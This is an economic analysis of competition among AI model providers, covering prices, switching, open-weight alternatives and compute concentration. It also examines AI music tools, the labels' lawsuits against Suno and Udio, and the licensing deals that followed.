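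*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied prices and use on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. The number of model developers on OpenRouter grew from 43 to 85 during 2025. The number with closed models stayed at 10 from April, so all later growth came from developers of open-weight models.

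Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. The price of any given level of ability has also fallen quickly, by a factor of roughly a thousand according to the journal version of Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis's paper.

Closed providers seldom cut the price of an existing model. They tend to release a better one at the same price, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. A toolmaker therefore gets a better model but doesn't necessarily pay less.

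Companies that host open-weight models compete with each other, but imperfectly. The number of hosting companies on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each, but 137 had only one. Prices for the same model also varied widely. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that raises its price by 10% loses only about a tenth of its traffic for that model, at least in the short run, which is surprisingly little when other hosts offer the same model. The $1 price in the example is therefore a little optimistic, although a toolmaker can look for a cheap host or rent computers and run the model itself.

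### Do customers actually switch?

Customers don't stay with an old AI model for long. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use there, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

Users are slower to change companies than to change models within the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model released the same month, seems to have attracted mostly new use.

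*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) shows that a cheaper model with a higher test score doesn't always win customers straight away. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding test, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cost $1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3 for Claude. Claude was still the most used model in both of the coding tools Fradkin examined. His data end less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's first release, so some users may not have had time to switch. Others may have preferred Claude for reasons the test didn't measure.

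Using several models makes it easier to leave one of them. On Azure, the share of businesses that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those businesses still used one model for over 90% of their work, and Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting.

These figures are a poor guide to competition between providers, because most of the closed models that Azure offered at the time came from OpenAI. A business that used two OpenAI models still had only one supplier, while a business that used OpenAI through Azure and Gemini through Google would appear in the figures to use only one model. Experimenting with a second provider can also give a customer some bargaining power. A toolmaker that sends 95% of its requests to Claude and 5% to Gemini has already done much of the work needed to switch.

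*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens by Aubakirova and others, reports that across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. They concluded that closed providers can charge high prices for important work. The comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price. When Demirer and colleagues compared different hosts of the same model, the estimated effect of price roughly doubled. Neither study shows how many customers Anthropic would lose if it doubled its prices.

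Other evidence suggests that customers pay more than they need to. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) cites research by Nagle and Yue, who found that closed models had 80% of the use on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much on average as open-weight models. Customers often chose closed models even when an open-weight model was cheaper and had better test scores. Nagle and Yue estimated that this cost users $24.8 billion in 2025.

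That estimate is shaky because it treats test scores as a measure of what a model is worth to a customer, and because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global use. Some customers presumably have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability or support. But whether customers stay for better service or out of habit, their provider has room to raise its price.

Open-weight models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December, after xAI released a cheap closed model for coding. (The introduction to the paper that reports these figures says the share stayed below 30%, which doesn't match the paper's chart.) Such large shifts within a year suggest that switching isn't very hard for developers who use OpenRouter. A large company with its own contracts and security checks would probably take longer to switch.

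### How far behind the alternatives are

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines their results on coding, science, office work and general questions into a single score. In October 2026, the leading companies' scores were close.

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
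| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |

A toolmaker that lost access to Claude Opus 5.5 could have moved to GPT-6 Astra, which scored one point lower. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have charged much more for a slightly better model, unless customers saw a difference that the tests didn't measure. In November, though, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, eight points above OpenAI's best result from October.

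Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model, although Moonshot hadn't yet released its weights when the October scores came out. It scored 12 points below the overall leader. Under the previous version of the index, the gap between open-weight and closed models was only 3 points.

Artificial Analysis had replaced several of the tests, so the wider gap doesn't mean that open-weight models got worse. About 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that aren't public. Developers can't easily train a model to do well on questions they haven't seen, so the new index may have removed an advantage that some open-weight models had. The new tests may also include more of the tasks that closed models do best.

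The gap looks smaller when measured in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. A toolmaker that had to rely on open-weight models would therefore have something like the best closed model from three months earlier.

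Test scores can overstate how useful a model is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that attracted enormous attention in January 2025. That is surely an exaggeration, but they think the open-weight models of summer 2026, such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic a lot of money. If that's right, open-weight models have become much more useful as a fallback.

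### Which creative jobs need the best model

None of these scores measures whether a joke is funny or a scene is well cut. Coding and science each make up a quarter of the Artificial Analysis index, so a 12-point gap matters more to someone building a game than to someone writing subtitles.

The models people choose for each kind of work are a better guide. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average test score of the models people used on OpenRouter in late 2025. It was 0.51 for programming, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation, while the best available model scored above 0.7. For translation, people paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens. People also mainly used weaker models for role-play, in which they write a story by talking to a character.

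A toolmaker probably has plenty of models to choose from for translating subtitles, tagging footage or drafting alternative captions. It may even prefer a weaker, cheaper one. In November, Meta's Muse Ember scored 36 and its Muse Wonder scored 44, but Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task. Someone captioning thousands of short videos would have little reason to pay for the stronger model.

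The evidence is mixed for work that depends on facts, such as a documentary script. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports tests of what 20 models know, scored from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, scored 0.340 and cost $0.42 per million output tokens. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.311 at $2.00, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.00. But GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are small closed models, and across all 20 models, higher prices generally went with more knowledge. A toolmaker could also give the model reliable sources, which would make its own knowledge less important.

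Having the best model matters most in long jobs where one mistake can spoil everything that follows. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to turn fifty hours of footage into a rough cut. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish without a mistake in about 67% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time would do so in about 30%. The weaker model would be little use for the rough cut, even though the two would seem almost equally good at writing a caption.

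Many creative tools do some work that a cheap model can handle and some that benefits from the best model. A video-editing program, for example, can use a cheap model for captions and the best one for rough cuts. The best model's provider then has some power over the price of rough cuts but very little over the price of captions.

### The case for natural monopoly

In the price example, the competition that protects the toolmaker depends on companies that are losing money. The second and third providers have spent a great deal on training their models, but they sell nothing when all three compete. If both left the market, the best provider could charge the full $10.

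Vipra and Korinek (2023) make a more general version of this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a lot, but each extra answer costs very little. The same model can also plan holidays and find errors in computer code, so its owner can spread the training cost over many kinds of customer.

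Suppose a model costs $900 million to train and $1 per task to run, and customers want 300 million tasks. If one company does all the work, its average cost is $4 per task. If three companies each train a model and split the work equally, their average cost is $10 per task. In terms of efficiency, two of the three training runs are a waste. Vipra and Korinek recognize that a single provider would also have a lot of power over its customers, and suggest regulating the most advanced providers somewhat like public utilities.

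Training costs have also been rising quickly. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite estimates that spending on computing power for leading models had roughly tripled every year for fifteen years. If costs rise faster than revenue, the market can support fewer companies. For example, if the industry earns $12 billion a year after running costs, and each company has to spend $2 billion a year on new models to keep up, there is enough money for six companies. If earnings then double every year while the required spending triples, there is enough for four companies a year later and two the year after that. Korinek and Vipra don't claim to know whether costs or revenue will grow faster, because better models also attract more customers.

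They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and fought for customers, often at a loss. Eventually most ran out of money, and one or a few survivors began charging monopoly prices. Economists call this market tipping. Korinek and Vipra identify four forces behind it:

- Large companies had lower average costs.
- Each new user made the service more attractive to others.
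- Data from users helped to improve the service.
- Users tended to stay with what they knew.

The cost advantages are at least as strong in AI, and users' habits matter there too. The other two forces, network effects and data from users, are weaker. Someone who writes scripts with ChatGPT gains little from other people joining it, whereas a social network is useless without other people. Conversations with users help train better models, but Korinek and Vipra say they aren't the main source of improvement. If extra data becomes less valuable as a company collects more of it, smaller rivals may find it easier to catch up.

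The early evidence went against a monopoly. When Vipra and Korinek published their first version in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI's best model still led, but users could be expected to prefer it to Google's in only about 55% of direct comparisons. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The 2024 paper describes fierce competition and treats concentration as a future risk.

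Küsters and Kullas, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, also changed their minds. In March 2024 they expected the leading company to take most of the market. By January 2026 they found models "notably more competitive" than they had anticipated, with open-weight models providing real alternatives and different companies leading in different kinds of work. That split in leadership helps solve the problem in the price example, because a company that comes second for captions may come first for coding and earn enough there to survive.

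Küsters and Kullas warn that this competition may be fragile because the next generation of models will cost so much. Market-tipping theory also predicts many new companies and low prices in the early years, so the current evidence can't rule out tipping. Evidence that several providers could pay for new models from their own profits would be much more reassuring than another year of price cuts funded by investors.

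### Chips, cloud capacity and data

All of these models need computing power, and its supply is far more concentrated than the supply of models. Nvidia has between 80% and 92% of the market for AI chips, depending on what is counted, according to Küsters and Kullas. Many AI developers have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and would have to rewrite much of it to use another company's chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63% of the cloud market in the second quarter of 2025.

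Building more capacity is expensive. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to the OECD, which cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. New data centres also need electricity and connections to the grid, which are scarce in some places.

A toolmaker can replace one model with another, but it needs both a model and computing power. In this respect, a chip company and an AI provider resemble two majors more than two rival AI providers do. If a chip shortage raised the cost of running each model in the example from $1 to $3, the best provider would charge $5 and the toolmaker would keep $5 instead of $7. An open-weight model would also cost $2 more to run, so switching to one wouldn't avoid the increase.

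There are some ways around the bottleneck. Google makes its own AI chips, and newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave specialize in renting out computers for AI. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at only $5.6 million. Korinek and Vipra point out that training figures usually leave out the earlier trial runs, so a newcomer would need to spend more. But a toolmaker that falls back on an open-weight model pays only to run it.

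Data is probably a smaller barrier, but it is becoming more expensive. OpenAI's licence with the publisher News Corp was reportedly worth over $250 million over five years. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to settle a copyright case by paying authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work. At that rate, 100,000 books would cost a newcomer $300 million. Developers can reduce this cost by using text that other models generate, as DeepSeek did with 600,000 examples of reasoning. Küsters and Kullas consider data a moderate concern and computing power the most urgent one.

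### What would end substitution

A provider whose model was much better than the others could charge much more. If the best model in the example became worth $20 while the others stayed the same, its price would rise from $3 to $13. The toolmaker would still keep $7, as long as the provider was willing to sell. But if the provider kept the model for its own editor, users would have to choose between a tool with a $20 model and one with an $8 model, and most would probably leave the independent tool. This is more likely to happen to software that makes rough cuts than to software that writes captions, because there is a limit to how much captions can improve.

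AI could itself cause such a lead. Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which the company with the best internal model uses it to develop the next one faster. Rivals would fall further behind unless the most advanced models became harder to improve. Korinek and Vipra think the leading company might gain a large monopoly if a model could eventually improve itself without human help.

Even if every company benefited from AI-assisted research, falling back on an older model could mean giving up more performance than before. Suppose the best closed models gain four points on a test every three months, and open-weight models follow the same path three months later, so they trail by four points. If research then speeds up threefold for everyone and open-weight models stay three months behind, Raschka's measure wouldn't change, but the gap would grow to twelve points.

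A toolmaker can also become tied to a model that isn't much better than the alternatives. If switching would cost it the equivalent of $2 per task in rewriting instructions, testing results and fixing what breaks, the best provider in the example can charge it $5 instead of $3. New customers would still get the lower price if the provider could tell them apart from existing ones.

Agents are likely to make switching models harder. A chatbot that suggests a headline is easy to replace, but an agent that manages a studio's footage may depend on dozens of connections to other software. The OECD adds that security concerns could lead customers to prefer one company that supplies both the model and the security. Stored conversations can also discourage switching. Küsters and Kullas say users can't take theirs to another provider, and suggest requiring dominant providers to supply complete copies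 that other software can read. Toolmakers can partly protect themselves by keeping project files and users' preferences on their own systems. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter also make switching easier, for a fee of about 5%.

None of this would help a toolmaker that all the leading providers refused to supply. The providers could agree to refuse, although Vipra and Korinek knew of no collusion between AI providers in 2023. Each provider could also decide to refuse independently. The OECD mentions that Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected companies because of cybersecurity concerns. Rivals with similarly capable models might well share those concerns, and a small toolmaker might not be among the companies that any provider selects.

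In the price example, once the two best providers have refused, the toolmaker keeps $6 per task if the third model is open-weight and nothing if it is closed. Open-weight models are therefore very valuable even to toolmakers that never use them. But developers' reasons for giving these models away can change. According to Korinek and Vipra, Meta published its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and had started too late to sell a leading model. A company that catches up with the leaders may decide to sell its next model instead.

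## Who controls the models behind music, image and video tools

The maker of a creative tool can train its own model or offer other companies' models. SongDuet, a small music app, lets users pick from Google's Lyria, ElevenLabs Music, MiniMax, Mureka and some open models each time they make a song, according to Vibed Market's *SongDuet*. If Google withdrew Lyria, SongDuet's users could switch to another model.

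Suno and Udio train their own models. The Citizen's *Spotify, Universal strike deal for fan AI remixes* calls them the two dominant AI music apps. Hu (2026) reports in *A scoop on Udio's upcoming app, Starstruck* that by late February 2026 Suno had 2 million paying subscribers and was earning about $300 million a year. Google has far more money and its own music model, so being a frontier provider doesn't guarantee the lead in every creative market.

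Image, video and writing tools also differ in whose models they use. In 2025, Adobe's Firefly offered Adobe's own models alongside ones from Google, OpenAI and two specialists, Runway and Black Forest Labs. Midjourney made images with models it had trained itself. Sudowrite, a tool for novelists, offered its own models as well as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. An illustrator using Firefly could have switched to another supplier's models if one supplier's became unavailable, while Midjourney users depended on a single supplier.

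Suno's customers depend on it in the same way. When Suno released its v6 models on September 9, 2026, it retired all earlier models, so a musician who preferred the sound of an older one could no longer use it.

An open-weight model would avoid this problem, but the early ones for music were limited. Stability AI's Stable Audio Open, from 2024, makes clips of up to 47 seconds and can't produce realistic singing. YuE, from early 2025, makes whole songs with vocals, but it ranked behind Suno's best model of the time in its developers' listening tests. Later open models have probably narrowed the gap.

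### How recordings become a music model

The major labels have an unusual role in AI music because they own much of the material that developers want for training. Universal Music Group (2024) told the US Copyright Office that a developer copies recordings from digital sources, removes duplicates and poor-quality files, and then adjusts the model's parameters until it produces music that matches a written prompt.

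Suno has admitted in court that it used "tens of millions" of recordings and got audio from YouTube with a download program called YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). Suno says this is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, because it copied the recordings out of public view to create a product that doesn't infringe them. It also notes that the labels don't appear to allege that its songs copy the recordings they are suing over.

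Sony Music (2026) argues the opposite about Udio. It says Udio copied Sony's recordings to make music that competes with and replaces them. This matters because US courts consider the effect on the market for the original when they decide whether copying was fair use.

### The lawsuits in December 2026

The three majors sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Sony is still suing both, and Universal is still suing Suno.

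The first Suno case covers 560 recordings. After getting access to Suno's training data, Universal and Sony filed a second suit in September 2026 over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Sony also filed a second suit against Udio over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was quintessential fair use*.

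US law sets a range of damages for each work. The labels want up to $150,000 per recording, while Suno and Udio argue for as little as $200 if they lose.

| Suit | Recordings | At $200 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 2024 | 560 | $112,000 | $84 million |
| Universal and Sony against Suno, 2026 | 60,202 | $12 million | $9.0 billion |
| Sony against Udio, 2026 | 30,117 | $6 million | $4.5 billion |

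Suno could easily pay the lower amounts, but $9 billion would be 30 years of revenue at its February 2026 rate.

A ruling on fair use is still some way off. In the first Suno case, both sides have until June 22, 2027 to ask the judge to decide without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Suno wants the second case to wait for that decision. In Sony's original case against Udio, a judge has told Udio to hand over a sample of users' prompts and the resulting songs by December 18, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

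Suno could win on fair use and still lose over how it got the recordings. Universal and Sony allege that it bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading and so broke a separate law. Suno has called this claim "a gambit" to get around fair use. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026) suggests that the allegation could also weaken the fair-use defence.

In May 2026, a US judge allowed independent musicians to proceed with a similar claim against Udio, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). In July, Suno lost a copyright case in Munich to GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters.

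Frontier providers face music lawsuits too. According to Fortune (2026), music companies had filed five against Anthropic by September 2026, including one that covers more than 20,000 works and seeks over $3 billion. Anthropic also argues fair use.

### What the licences allow

The new licences cover both tools that make original songs and tools that rework existing ones. Suno still makes original songs from a description. Users of Udio's planned app, Starstruck, will have to choose a known artist and song. They can then cover the song, rewrite its music, change its genre or put new words to the artist's voice. Spotify's planned add-on will also make covers and remixes.

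| | Suno v6 | Udio's Starstruck | Spotify's add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majors that have licensed it | Warner | Universal and Warner | Universal |
| Who decides whether music is included | Rights holders choose the training music; artists will opt in to later products built around them | Artists and songwriters opt in | Artists and songwriters opt in |
| How rights holders earn | A share of Suno's revenue | A royalty each time a user makes something | Income on top of normal streaming royalties |
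| Where a finished song can go | Outside Suno, within download limits | Nowhere outside the app | Any Spotify user can play it |

The details about Starstruck come from Hu's report on an April 2026 demonstration. Music In Africa's *Spotify, UMG announce AI-powered covers and remix feature* is the source for who can play songs from Spotify's add-on.

Klay, a start-up in Los Angeles, has licences from all three majors and their publishing arms, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Sony and Warner strike licensing deals with new AI music platform*. The licences let Klay train models on the majors' music for a planned subscription service, but the companies haven't disclosed the financial terms. Universal and Warner have also formed partnerships with Stability AI to build music tools. Little is public about how artists will be paid under those partnerships.

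Artists may have less say over training than "opt-in" suggests. Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said Warner had decided which music to hand over, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). Warner may have asked its artists first, but that is a matter between Warner and its artists. Universal's deal with Udio seems to give artists more control. They opt in to both training and remixing and earn money from each, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*.

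Paying fairly for the recordings used in training is also difficult. When a songwriter asked whether Udio could tell which training recordings had influenced a particular output, its chief executive, Andrew Sanchez, essentially said no. Starstruck can pay the artist whose song a user picks, but it has no way to measure how much the model learned about drumming from someone else's record. Suno has a similar problem with songs that name no artist, and it leaves its partners to divide their share of the revenue.

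Warner's chief executive presents this as new income and says the company's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Some musicians don't trust the major labels to pass it on. Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reports that the American Federation of Musicians sued both companies over money from their AI settlements.

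Songwriters may earn more from AI licensing deals than from ordinary streaming. Kobalt, which represents songwriters, said its deal with Udio would pay them "significantly more" than streaming does. Its deal with ElevenLabs splits the money equally between songs and recordings.

### Taking the song away

Universal wants AI-made songs to stay in what the industry calls a walled garden, where users can make and play songs but not download them. Under Starstruck's rules, a fan pays to make a song and listen to it inside the app, and the chosen artist's rights holder owns the song.

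Sanchez says most artists and rights holders will not take part without this much control. Universal's concern is understandable, because a fan who could download a convincing new Taylor Swift song could also upload it to Spotify.

Suno's position is "open studios, not walled gardens". Paying subscribers own what they make, although Suno doesn't promise that it will qualify for copyright. Since September 2026, Suno has limited downloads to 20 a month on its $8 plan and 60 on its $24 plan, which works out at 40 cents per song on either. Free users get seven downloads in total.

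These limits hardly affect someone making an album, but they make mass uploading more expensive. Downloading 10,000 songs in a month would take 500 of the cheaper accounts and cost $4,000. Suno's terms also forbid users from getting around the limits by "stream ripping", which the labels accuse Suno of doing on YouTube.

Becoming a walled garden seems to have hurt Udio. Hu found that the most popular songs on its website got around 100 plays a month, while Suno's regularly passed 200,000. Udio was already neglecting its website to work on Starstruck, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. But people often make funny covers to send to friends, which a walled garden prevents.

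A ban on exporting the music would be a much bigger problem for a film-maker. She needs to put the music in her film, so she couldn't use Starstruck, however good it sounded. She could use Suno or one of SongDuet's models instead.

### Can a developer train without one of the majors?

A Spotify subscriber wants a particular song, but a model could probably learn what a chorus sounds like from either Universal's recordings or Sony's. If so, the two companies' recordings are substitutes for training, even though they are complements for streaming.

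Suppose a music generator would be worth $100 million to its developer if it trained on all three majors' recordings, $95 million with any two and $85 million with any one. Each major splits the gain from its licence equally with the developer. With the other two licences in place, a major's licence adds $5 million, so each major gets $2.5 million. If the product were worthless without all three catalogues, each major would get $25 million, as in the earlier streaming example.

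| | Needs every catalogue | Can train on any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if one major refuses | $100 million | $5 million |
| Fee for each major | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Total fees | $75 million | $7.5 million |
| Total fees if two majors merge | $67 million | $10 million |

A merger now raises the developer's costs. The merged company could withhold two catalogues at once, which would cost the developer $15 million, so it could charge $7.5 million instead of the $5 million the two companies charged in total before merging. Universal's claim that buying EMI would lower prices wouldn't hold for training data of this kind.

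Suno's v6 is the best real evidence that one catalogue can replace another in training. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on music from Warner and other partners, without any data from Universal or Sony, and that v6 is its best model yet. Brody said much of the improvement in these models comes from things other than training data.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The claim about quality comes from Suno, which sells the model. Suno also trained v6 on users' preferences, which it collects by producing two versions of each song and recording which one the user likes better. Any preferences it collected before the launch must have been about songs made by its older models, which had trained on unlicensed recordings. Some of what Suno learned from Universal's and Sony's music could have reached v6 that way.

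Universal and Sony also say Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026). No court has ruled on this claim.

Suno's v6 had music from one major and from BMG, one of the largest independents. So even if Suno is right, v6 shows that a developer may not need Universal or Sony, but not that it can do without all three majors. A developer might also struggle with a style of music if one company owned most of the good recordings in that style.

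### Famous songs and past copying

Substitution works much less well when the user wants a particular artist. Someone who asks for a reggae version of a Drake song won't be satisfied with a reggae version of someone else's.

Covers can make the catalogues complements again. Suppose each major has a third of the artists and a third of the songs, and users want to hear any artist sing any song. A tool with licences from two majors has two-thirds of each, but can offer only 4/9, or 44%, of the possible pairings. Adding the third major would more than double the number of pairings. Still, no single major is quite essential, because the tool can operate with the pairings it has. Udio is building Starstruck without Sony.

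Suno also faces lawsuits over unlicensed imitations. Jason Isbell and three other artists allege that it commercially exploited their names and likenesses without consent. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that a suit over Elvis Presley's music accuses Suno of copying his voice. Even if a developer settled every claim over training, it could still need permission to sell imitations of an artist's voice.

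Each major also has its own bargaining power from its claims over past copying. A developer that copied recordings from all three has to settle with all three, because any one of them might win enough to bankrupt it. Suno's deal with Warner doesn't reduce what it might owe Sony, so Sony can hold out for a high price even if its recordings would barely improve Suno's next model.

A developer that gets licences before it starts training doesn't have this problem. It can start with whichever majors offer good terms and leave out the others, as long as it isn't selling covers of their songs. Klay got licences from all three majors anyway, perhaps because of what it wants to build, or perhaps because that was the safest way to avoid being sued.

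If US courts decide that training is fair use, developers will have much less reason to pay rights holders for it. The majors would keep more of their power over covers and remixes, which use a song or an artist's voice directly. This may be one reason Universal has concentrated on licensing products that work with known songs.

### How streaming services treat AI-made songs

A Suno user who wants an audience still has to get the song onto a streaming service, usually through a distributor, which can refuse it. In April 2026, Believe, which owns TuneCore, blocked music made with Suno. In September, Believe became one of Suno's licensing partners, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). As a partner, it helps train Suno's models.

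Spotify accepts AI-made music but has banned music that imitates a specific artist without permission. In March 2026, Apple introduced software to detect AI-made tracks, according to *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* (Boles, 2026). But its "Made With AI" labels rely on record companies and distributors to say which tracks need them, so those who don't want a track labeled can avoid it by not reporting the track.

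Deezer went further in 2025, when it began labelling fully AI-made tracks and leaving them out of its recommendations. Streaming services chose nearly a third of what UK listeners streamed in 2021, so a track could lose a good part of its potential audience under a rule like Deezer's. The loss is probably worse for a new song by an unknown uploader, because few people will search for it.

The amount of this music is growing quickly. Universal and Sony's second complaint against Suno cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads in July 2026. Uploads are a poor measure of listening, though, since anyone can upload many songs that nobody plays.

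AI tracks that people do play reduce other tracks' share of royalties under the pro-rata formula. Apple told the court that it "does not currently exclude AI-generated content from its royalty pool". But Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, told investors in March 2026 that Universal's agreements include "anti-AI dilution provisions". He also said the company saw no sign that dilution was seriously affecting its revenue.

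Suno argues that guaranteed minimum payments protect the labels from any dilution, but they would help only if dilution became severe. In the earlier example, a major normally earned £1.56 per subscriber and was guaranteed £1.20. If AI tracks reduced everyone's share by the same proportion, they would have to take about 23% of all streams before the guarantee raised the major's payment. A clause excluding AI tracks from the royalty pool would protect the major starting with the first AI stream. It would also protect self-releasing musicians, although they lack the bargaining power to demand one.

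### Do the majors control the services' rules?

Suno accuses the major labels of misusing copyright by using their catalogues to make streaming services adopt rules against AI music. It cites Universal's withdrawal from TikTok in 2024, which it says was over AI demands. It has asked a court to make Apple testify about its licensing talks with Universal and Sony.

Suno also wants to know whether Apple has ever assessed running Apple Music without one or both of the two majors' catalogues. An answer would give unusually direct evidence of how much a streaming service needs each major. Apple objects that the request is too broad and would expose its AI strategy to a possible competitor.

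The accusation is plausible because a service that needs every major label has good reason to accept a clause about AI. But Apple's statement about its royalty pool suggests that the majors can't dictate every rule. Services also have their own reasons to act against AI tracks, including fraud and listener complaints.

Udio also relies on streaming services to keep songs inside its walled garden. It plans to put an inaudible watermark in every Starstruck song and create a digital fingerprint, so that distributors and streaming services can recognise the song if someone uploads it. If Spotify checks for these fingerprints and a smaller service doesn't, people can still upload the song to the smaller service.

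Spotify also has a commercial interest in how it applies its rules. It has over 290 million paying subscribers and will soon sell AI covers and remixes, competing with Udio and Suno. If it labels or hides songs made with other companies' tools while recommending songs that fans make with its own, Suno's users will find it harder to reach listeners, even if their songs are just as good.
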